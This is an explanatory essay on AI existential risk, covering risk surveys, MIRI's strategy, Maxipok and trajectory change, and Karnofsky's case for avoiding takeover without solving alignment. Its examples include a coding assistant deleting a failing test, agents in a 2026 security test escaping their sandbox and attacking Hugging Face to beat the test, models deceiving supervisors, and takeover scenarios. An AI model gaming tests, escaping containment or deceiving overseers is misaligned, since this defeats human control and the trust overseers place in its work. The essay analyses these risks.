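# If alignment is not solved: partial success, dignity and the value of marginal effort against existential risk

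## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Nobody has solved it for systems more capable than people, but several companies are trying to build such systems. Some researchers expect the companies to succeed before anyone solves alignment, and expect the result to be a catastrophe. A person who agrees with them has to decide whether more work on alignment is still worth doing.

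The question of whether to work on alignment when success is unlikely has two simple, opposing answers. Both treat the future as either saved or lost, and both depend on numbers that hardly anyone can estimate well. The first is that if failure is close to certain, another year of research will probably change nothing, and a researcher could spend that year fighting malaria or raising children. The second is that the loss would be so large that a tiny improvement in the odds might justify a whole career.

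### Terms

AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those its makers intended. For example, a programmer might ask a coding assistant to fix a bug. An aligned assistant would repair the code, but a misaligned one might delete the test that exposed the bug, because its training rewarded passing tests.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned systems gain effective control of the world against human wishes, for example by running the power grids and armies that people would need to switch them off. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. A global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. An existential catastrophe doesn't require an AI takeover, since a human cult could end the species with an engineered virus. Some people also think that a takeover by systems that kept most human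 values would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

People in this debate use terms from economics to describe what one person contributes. Marginal effort is the next unit of work or money added to what others already contribute, such as a forty-first researcher on a topic that has forty. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a laboratory hires Ana, and would otherwise have hired Ben, who is nine-tenths as productive, then Ana's counterfactual effect in that job is a tenth of her output (before counting what each would have done elsewhere). Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of ten lives.

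The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, so a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. If a piece of work doubles those odds to 2 to 999, the chance of survival rises to 2/(2 + 999), or about 0.2%. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, this work raises the log odds from about −9.96 to about −8.96, a gain of one, or one bit. A gain of one bit always doubles the odds, but its effect on the chance of survival depends on the starting chance. It adds about 0.1 percentage points to a 0.1% chance, but nearly 17 points to a 50% chance, raising it to about 67%.

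### What "failing to solve alignment" can mean

People use this phrase for at least three different situations, and a lot of talking past each other comes from sliding between them.

The phrase "alignment is not solved" sometimes describes the state of knowledge. In this sense, powerful AI arrives and no general solution exists, meaning no method that anyone has good reason to trust for systems of any capability. Everybody could still survive. Developers might keep their systems weak or closely supervised, governments might halt the work, or the systems might turn out well for reasons nobody fully understands. If this is what failure means, the next thing to judge is whether people could stay in control without a general method.

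Sometimes it describes the systems themselves. A partly aligned system does what its makers intend most of the time but departs from it in ways that range from annoying to alarming. Current systems fit this description. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test worked and to beat it, according to the account of the investigation in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report. The agents were pursuing something close to their assigned task, by means their makers did not want. Alignment in such systems is a matter of degree. Whether safety work has achieved anything so far depends on how much it has changed that degree, and so does whether an AI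 that cared about people only a little would leave them anything worth having.

And sometimes the phrase refers to an event, that misaligned AI has actually taken control. This is the meaning that bears on how much is at stake and how much of a life to devote to preventing such a takeover.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to there being no general solution in time, 40% to a takeover given that, and 70% to a takeover being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 25%. A second person who accepts the 90% and the 70% but assigns only 5% to the takeover step gets about 3%. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of eight even though they agree that alignment will probably go unsolved.

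The chain also leaves something out, because a solution can exist and go unused. In May 2021 a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on alignment longer than almost anyone, sent two questions to about 117 people who study long-term AI risk. One asked for the chance that the future loses most of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research. The other asked for the chance of such a loss because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave medians of 20% and 30%. Several of them explained the gap in the same way: whoever builds the system might ignore the research or apply it badly. ("Most of its value" is a slight sharpening. The questionnaire spoke of a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and some readers of the published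 results later questioned its author's view that losing a tenth would qualify.)

### How likely people think catastrophe is

The estimates run from well under 1% to near certainty. The best-known low figures come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which paired domain experts with superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with a strong competitive record, gave a much higher estimate that year, but for a different question.

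The largest samples come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The most general version of the question received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces these figures and the question's wording. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

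| When people answered | Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (older) | Five MIRI staff | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended; no deadline | Median 70%, mean 80% |
| 2022 (older) | Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 (older) | Domain experts in the tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
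| 2022 (older) | Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% |
| 2023 (older) | AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers in the next AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports it | The same outcome; no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
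| February 2026 | 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The top and bottom estimates in this table differ by a factor of more than 180, partly because the groups were estimating different things. The superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by a fixed date, whereas the MIRI staff, of whom only five responded, estimated the chance of any drastic loss of value, ever. One respondent at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Whether that answer looks optimistic or pessimistic depends on which outcome is being estimated.

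Who answers matters at least as much. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to self-selection, though the wording also differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart. The summit sample is self-selected too, since people rarely make a career of existential risk unless they think the risk is substantial.

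The AI Impacts surveys have less of this problem but have others. AI Impacts sent the 2024 questionnaire to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a more basic complaint about the 2023 survey. He declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk view.

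Wording can also change the answers substantially, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds throughout surveys of this kind. In the 2024 responses, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked instead when every occupation could run without people, they said 2098. Two nearly equivalent questions about dates produced answers 56 years apart, so the precision of a 10% median for something as hard to picture as extinction deserves little trust.

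The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% probably also overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose by about two percentage points. The newer result was more than 18 months old when it was published.

Since then, most public estimates have come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the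 same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

The 10% estimates that recur in these reports don't amount to a consensus, because they refer to different outcomes and periods. Hubinger and Hinton mean the death of everyone within ten years. The AI Impacts median also covers disempowerment and has no deadline. More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports this estimate a few lines after Hinton's,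 although most of humanity would survive the event it describes.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study in which researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can put 10% on extinction and still worry more about disinformation. But it suggests that many people who give that estimate don't let it guide how they live.

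None of these groups has a track record on questions like this one. The AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. The superforecasters showed their skill on questions that resolved within a few years, and they gave these answers before the release of ChatGPT. The surveys seem to support nothing more precise than a range from a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. At a 10% risk, survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe, and the case for working on the problem resembles the ordinary case for preventing a serious accident. Whether to go on when failure is the likely outcome is a harder question, and it arises only for people whose estimates are close to the top row of the table. They are a minority but have had an outsized influence on the debate.

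### How MIRI changed course

Much of that debate started inside MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of agents, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. His April 2022 post advised people to stop counting on survival and to aim at dying with more dignity, which he measured in log odds.

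After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and after Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. This led MIRI to change its priorities during 2023. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers would achieve more than appeals to the public.

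MIRI now publicly argues for a conditional conclusion, which Yudkowsky and Soares made the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. In the terms above, they hold that without a general solution, takeover and extinction are almost inevitable, so the remaining hope is that nobody builds such an AI. By the end of 2025, MIRI's governance staff had drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building it. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year, well within its annual range for 2019 to 2024, and planned to spend more in 2026.

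## Deciding what counts as success

MIRI's treaty aims only at human survival. To judge what a year of work is worth, we need to know whether survival is the only goal worth pursuing. If almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible, then all that matters is the chance of reaching one of the good ones, and almost nothing counts as partial success. But if futures range continuously from terrible to wonderful, a slightly better future is also worth working for, including one in which people have lost control.

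### Bostrom's rule and its condition

The best-known case for judging success only by the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom observed that the reachable universe could support a vast number of happy lives, so each year of delay in settling it means many of them are never lived. He concluded that a utilitarian should still put safety far ahead of speed, because a catastrophe would lose nearly all of that future and a delay only a tiny fraction. He later condensed this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe.

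Ten years later, Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that the far future matters most but thought Bostrom's argument supported a broader aim. Beckstead called any lasting shift in how the world develops a trajectory change. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. The drafting of the US Constitution is a smaller one, since the drafters could easily have written something else and later generations have found the text hard to alter. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a somewhat worse constitution, but Beckstead pointed out that extra work doesn't always achieve more when it goes to the bigger problem.

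Bostrom replied by e-mail that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, until only "do what is best" remains and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He wrote that Maxipok depends on likely futures falling into two distinct groups, very good and very bad, and that thinking in terms of existential risk is useful to the extent that they do. If many roughly equally plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are, people need "a more complicated calculation". He leaned towards the two groups, because extinction is "quite dichotomous" and perhaps many civilisations that are good enough would converge on the best possible one. He offered this idea of convergence as "a thought" and gave no argument for it.

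### The more complicated calculation

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a version of that calculation. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if the world avoids one. They measure value relative to catastrophe, so catastrophe itself counts as zero and the expected value of the future is P × K. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money:

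gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb, which they call existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb), which they call trajectory impact, is the gain from making a surviving world better. The two terms add up to PxKx − PbKb. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the same product appears as "Surviving" times "Flourishing".

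Their main example is a choice about world government. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If K without the world government is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Anyone following Maxipok would form the government and leave the future worse in expectation.

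The example depends heavily on the size of the risk. The world government is worth having only if the risk it removes is above 5%. At 25%, the median estimate from the February 2026 summit, a government that removed all of the risk and reduced the future's value by the same amount as in the example would raise expected value from 0.75 to 0.95. So people with high estimates of the risk lose much less by following Maxipok than people with low estimates.

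MacAskill and Assadi argue against a strict form of Maxipok, not against its use as a loose suggestion. The strict form says that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best on existential impact alone. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Someone who accepted this could ignore K and lose almost nothing.

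### Whether futures really fall into two groups

Ignoring K would be safe if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for their more exact version of Bostrom's condition. It says that the difference intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or around some high value, and that nothing anyone does can move an outcome out of those two clusters. Maxipok then follows given two further assumptions, neither very demanding. The first is that people can shift a meaningful amount of probability from one cluster to the other, and the second is that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them.

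Bostrom himself expected two groups because he thought societies might converge, with any society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value improving until it reached 90%. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Such a ruler might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded.

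The convergence argument also has an economic version. People's appetite for personal comforts weakens as they get richer, but their appetite for doing good may not. The immensely rich people of the future would then spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. But other appetites might not weaken either, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. People with sincere moral aims could also be wrong about morality and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

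These replies show only that convergence could fail, not that it usually would. One reader on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, argued that people who want to do what is right, but are unsure what that is, should move towards agreement as they pool their evidence. The reader conceded that this fails for people with fixed causes, since someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows could share every fact they know and still disagree.

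A ceiling on value could produce two groups without any convergence. On views of this kind the value of a world is

V = f(v1 + v2 + … + vn)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f is a function that always rises but levels off below a fixed limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion people at any one time, free, at peace and wonderfully happy, with the Earth's environment restored. Common sense puts this near the best possible. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of it for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If so, many surviving futures might end up near the ceiling. (A ceiling also blocks the argument that a minute chance of a large enough prize outweighs everything else.)

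The ceiling on value has to fall within a fairly narrow range, though. If it is too high, most surviving futures fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the present world has nearly reached it and the long-term future hardly matters. Suffering is a harder problem, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, whatever the starting number, so badness appears to have no floor. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst possible future could then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, and anyone who believed this might have to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok is for. A defender of Maxipok could put a floor on badness too, but would then have to accept that agony throughout a galaxy is hardly worse than agony throughout one solar system.

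MacAskill and Assadi also consider whether the best use of resources, which they call "valorium", might be vastly better than nearly every other likely use. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, valorium is whatever physical arrangement yields the most pleasure per joule. If everything else a civilisation is likely to make yields less than a thousandth as much, then any future that doesn't consist of valorium is worth roughly nothing by comparison. Most possible arrangements of matter are surely worthless, but this doesn't show that the likely ones are, since people can deliberately make rare arrangements, such as working cars.

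The evidence about likely uses is thin. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the next most intense, so differences at the top may be large. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives, and three days of the best experience possible followed by nearly ten years of no net wellbeing. The three days would be better if the best possible experience were much more than a thousand times better, but few people would find the choice obvious. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, and it would be hard to justify anything firmer, because a twofold difference between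 two remembered experiences is very little evidence about a thousandfold difference across everything a civilisation might build.

Even if valorium exists, several groups might share the universe, and only some might want to make it. If valorium-makers hold half the star systems, the future has about half the value of the best possible one. Increasing their share to 51% would raise the future's value to about 51% of the best possible, without preventing any catastrophe. This seems to be the strongest argument against Dichotomy, because it works whether or not the best uses of resources are far better than the rest.

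This depends on how many groups there are. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that if thousands of independent groups divide up space, their differences average out, and most surviving futures end up with similar totals. Nobody could then change K much, and preventing extinction before the division would again matter most. If there are only two or three blocs, for example because a few governments or companies control the most capable AI, a single negotiation could change the total a great deal.

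MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument starts from uncertainty about whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling and how good the best uses of resources are. Someone who averages over pictures of the future with two clusters and pictures without them gets a distribution with plenty of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because if the best futures were a thousand times better on the two-cluster picture, that picture would dominate expected value even for someone who gave it a 10% chance. They reply that the best futures would be that much better only on some contested ways of comparing value across moral theories. The same methods would give overwhelming weight to stranger theories on which the best uses are ten billion times better, and so on without end. This is a good reason to distrust those methods, but it is less clearly a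 reason to be confident that the middle of the distribution matters.

### Lock-in

Maxipok could also be defended without Dichotomy, on the grounds that work on K is pointless because its effects fade. Empires fall and constitutions lapse, so a slightly better law about AI might leave no trace in ten thousand years, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism.

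If it were right, it would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, because a dictatorship would fade too. The only thing left to work on would be the survival of some civilisation descended from ours. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would remove the reason for working on alignment, since misaligned AI systems that killed everybody could carry on a civilisation of their own. Few people who fear AI would accept that conclusion. In a written debate on the EA Forum, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, said that such successors probably wouldn't matter morally. He put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% without an enforced global moratorium. MacAskill put the chance of permanently losing intelligent life from Earth at roughly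 1–5%, and much of the gap arises because he counts AI civilisations as survivors.

The main answer to persistence scepticism is lock-in, which happens when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways this could happen. First, a government could set artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to enforce a constitution. The AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against the original, so it wouldn't drift or die as human rulers do. Second, a group could take control of a star system. The distances between stars are so great that the group could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker, and whoever got there first might keep it indefinitely.

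Even temporary events could decide what gets locked in. A dictator who is secure for only ten years could use them to secure another twenty, reach AGI within those twenty, and then stay in power for good. If so, work to keep the most powerful countries democratic, or to settle the legal status of digital minds, could have effects that last as long as those of preventing extinction.

How much this matters depends on how likely lock-in is, and the experts are relying mostly on intuition. In the symposium, MacAskill called lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, felt that extinction was at least as likely, but added that he hadn't thought about it much. An AGI enforcer's values might also change. One EA Forum reader noted that a system that keeps learning may come to understand the terms of its constitution differently, and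 that its values could then shift while every copy still matched the original text.

### When survival is unlikely

Most of this argument assumes that the world will probably survive. The calculation changes when the odds of survival are poor, a case MacAskill and Assadi don't work through. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and a surviving world would achieve a tenth of that on average, so K is 0.1. One project would raise P by 0.01 and another would raise K by 0.01.

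If P is 0.8, the project that raises P gains 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while the project that raises K gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much. If P is 0.05, raising P still gains 0.001, but raising K gains 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, because the better world will probably never exist. Raising P becomes the better project when P falls below K, which is 10% here. An optimist should therefore put more weight than a pessimist on the quality of the future, relative to the chance of reaching it.

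The formula also leaves out something that pessimists have particular reason to care about. It treats everything that happens after failure as worth zero. If L is the value left after failure, the expected value of the future becomes

P × K + (1 − P) × L

At P = 0.05, raising L by 0.01 gains 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. That is more than nine times the gain from raising P and nineteen times the gain from raising K.

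| Improvement of 0.01, starting from K = 0.1 and L = 0 | Gain if P = 0.8 | Gain if P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| In P, the chance of avoiding failure | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| In K, the value if the world avoids failure | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| In L, the value left after failure | 0.002 | 0.0095 |

L is meaningful only if "failure" refers to an event, such as an AI takeover. If failure instead means existential catastrophe, L is close to zero by definition, and making the aftermath good enough would mean that no catastrophe had occurred. A positive L lowers the value of preventing failure, because raising P by 0.01 gains only 0.01 × (K − L). Raising L from zero to 0.05 halves that gain to 0.0005. If the aftermath held more suffering than good, L would be negative and preventing failure would be worth more.

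The three improvements in the table are not equally easy, although the table makes them look that way. People's chance of surviving a takeover is already uncertain, and nobody has shown how to raise the value of what follows by a hundredth of the value of the best possible future. That would be a large gain, since the surviving world is assigned only a tenth of that value.

Raising P by a hundredth is also harder from some starting points than from others. Moving from 80% to 81% takes about 0.09 bits of log odds, whereas moving from 5% to 6% takes about 0.28. If a given amount of work adds a fixed number of bits, the work that adds one percentage point at 80% adds only about 0.3 points at 5%, for a gain of roughly 0.0003. The project that raises K is then ahead again, with a gain of 0.0005, although its lead has shrunk from a factor of eight to less than two. So work on survival compares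 better when the odds are poor than when they are good, but whether it is the best option depends on how much the work can achieve.

Forethought concedes that K may be hard to change, writing of the work's tractability that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". MacAskill replied in the symposium that almost nobody has tried. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, and from that figure he calculated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He therefore expects people to fund work on survival as the danger becomes obvious. He doesn't expect the same for work on improving the use of distant star systems, or on improving L by making misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone.

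Other participants doubted the trillion-dollar figure because officials use the value of a statistical life to compare small safety measures and never meant it to put a price on extinction. MacAskill's better evidence is that dozens of organisations were doing useful work on AI takeover by 2025, although ten years earlier he had been sceptical that anyone could.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that some longtermists now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction. One possible cause Hutchinson suggests is that alignment looks more promising than it did. That would be a sensible response given the calculation above, because a higher P makes K matter more. Hutchinson also thinks the shift may have social causes, and isn't sure how much to read into it.

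### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

One reader on the EA Forum objected that MacAskill and Assadi had argued against a particularly strong form of Maxipok, which Bostrom may never have held. Bostrom himself had called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best. The reader wrote that a rule of thumb isn't true or false, and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules the same people might have used. Before giving it up, the reader wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, which a proof that such actions exist doesn't provide. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* partly answers this by proposing that people work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. However, people would still need a way to tell which events meet that threshold.

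The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave less than a tenth of its value. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. Nobody has good evidence about how many lock-ins are that bad. But if most are, the world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5% is an unusual case, and a person following Maxipok would seldom go wrong.

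Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another reader observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but that any decision about which values to lock in would divide them. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in the symposium, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

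The LessWrong post *Beyond Maxipok* tries to avoid that problem by leaving the values open. It recommends aiming for a world that can reflect well on what to do next, without yet committing to any particular way of reflecting. Survival is necessary for that but not sufficient, so the proposal adds to Maxipok rather than replacing it.

In practice, people often can't choose between P and K. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Discussion thread* on the subject rejected the choice as a poor guide to action because much existing work affects both. For example, an alignment method that makes an AI system follow its makers' intentions more closely lowers the chance of a takeover, but it also affects whose intentions shape the world if no takeover happens. If the makers work for a would-be dictator, the same method could raise P and lower K.

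## Avoiding takeover without having solved alignment

The chance of avoiding catastrophe depends a good deal on whether people can keep control of AI systems without a general method of aligning them. In his 2023 essay "Success without dignity", Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that people might manage this, partly through luck. The title is a response to Yudkowsky's advice to aim at dying with dignity.

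Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even under deliberately poor conditions. He assumed that the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI would hardly grow in size or influence and would produce no highly surprising insights. His estimate doesn't account for other ways the future could go wrong. He thought the odds were in the range where extra effort matters most, so he didn't offer them as a reason to relax.

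### How luck could be enough

Karnofsky first considered AI systems about as capable as people. He thought the usual training methods would probably make them dangerous, but found it plausible that aligning them would be easy. Developers pretrain a language model by training it to predict enormous quantities of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent if it earns a high score. Pretraining could give the model a humanlike concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little reinforcement learning might be enough to make the model act on it. The model would also have the concept of fooling its supervisor, but if developers ran even basic audits, attempts to do so might fail too often for training to reward them.

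Whether takeover can be avoided without solving alignment depends partly on how accurately models are scored in training, because a model that can raise its score by deceiving people will learn to deceive them. Rewarding each supervised step is also safer than rewarding only the result of a long task that nobody watched. Karnofsky considered it an open question whether capable systems naturally form ambitious goals of their own. He thought a few measures could help without any breakthrough, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, and searching for situations where a model misbehaves.

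Safe systems at one company wouldn't end the danger, because another company could build something more capable or take less care. But by then, copies of the safe systems could be working on alignment, monitoring and demonstrations of the danger. Karnofsky pointed out that this work wouldn't have to keep pace with AI capabilities for long. It might produce a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, or a demonstration so alarming that governments impose strict standards. AI might also become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. Any of these developments could leave aligned systems far more numerous than misaligned ones, and people could use the aligned systems to keep it that way.

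He expected society to handle all this badly, with standards that companies can game, imperfect security and reckless people in even the best laboratories. He compared such measures to a bednet full of holes. The holes are a fault, but they don't show that the net is useless or that the person sleeping under it will get malaria. He thought most successful human efforts look terrible from close up, and gave examples such as the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945.

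### The objections Karnofsky considered

AI systems might surpass their supervisors so quickly that nobody gets to use safe human-level ones. Karnofsky himself expected explosive growth, perhaps with only months between human-level AI and something far beyond it, but AI researchers could do a lot of work in those months. Growth might also come from running more copies of a system rather than making each copy smarter. He thought that would be easier to handle but less likely.

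Another objection is that a system can hardly reach human-level ability without acquiring ambitious aims its makers didn't intend. Karnofsky, who had discussed this at length with Soares, found it plausible but didn't accept it as the default. He could imagine becoming about 70% confident of Soares's view after a lot more thought, but doubted that many people were in a position to be certain.

Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe despite a large aligned majority. Karnofsky replied that there is little historical evidence for this. Capable people who want to cause mass destruction turn up from time to time, but none has yet managed anything on that scale without a following or a government. He added that a fairly small number of surviving humans might be enough to stop the misaligned systems, and that systems with poor odds of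 winning would have less reason to attack. The appeal to history seems weaker than the rest of his reply, because advanced AI could give attackers weapons that no individual has had before.

Karnofsky gave each objection less than a 50% chance of being right. If the three were independent and each had a 49% chance, all three would be wrong with a probability of 0.51³, or about 13%. He didn't make this calculation, and it is crude because the objections are probably correlated and one of them could be right without leading to a takeover. But it shows that his claim is modest, since someone could think each objection almost as likely as not to be right and still put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10%.

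### Why the first critical attempt might have to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find success with human-level systems reassuring, because those systems couldn't have taken over anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. In their 2025 book, he and Soares divide AI development into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals, and After, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers normally learn by letting things break and fixing them, but they can do this only if they survive the failures.

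The LessWrong discussion *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a longer version of the argument from the book's online supplement. It compares testing an AI to testing a colleague, Bob, for the job of national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to simulate a real opportunity for an AI to take power, or to read its internal states, but they would be relying on a theory of how its behaviour in the laboratory relates to its behaviour with real power. Nobody can test that theory until the AI has that power. If the AI has meanwhile built smarter successors, the theory must also cover how minds change from one generation to the next.

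*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes three comparisons from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The defects of a space probe may appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject Karnofsky's plan to have AI do the later alignment research. They argue that an AI able to discover good alignment techniques would already be too capable to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. If so, a huge AI workforce would produce more proposals that nobody could check.

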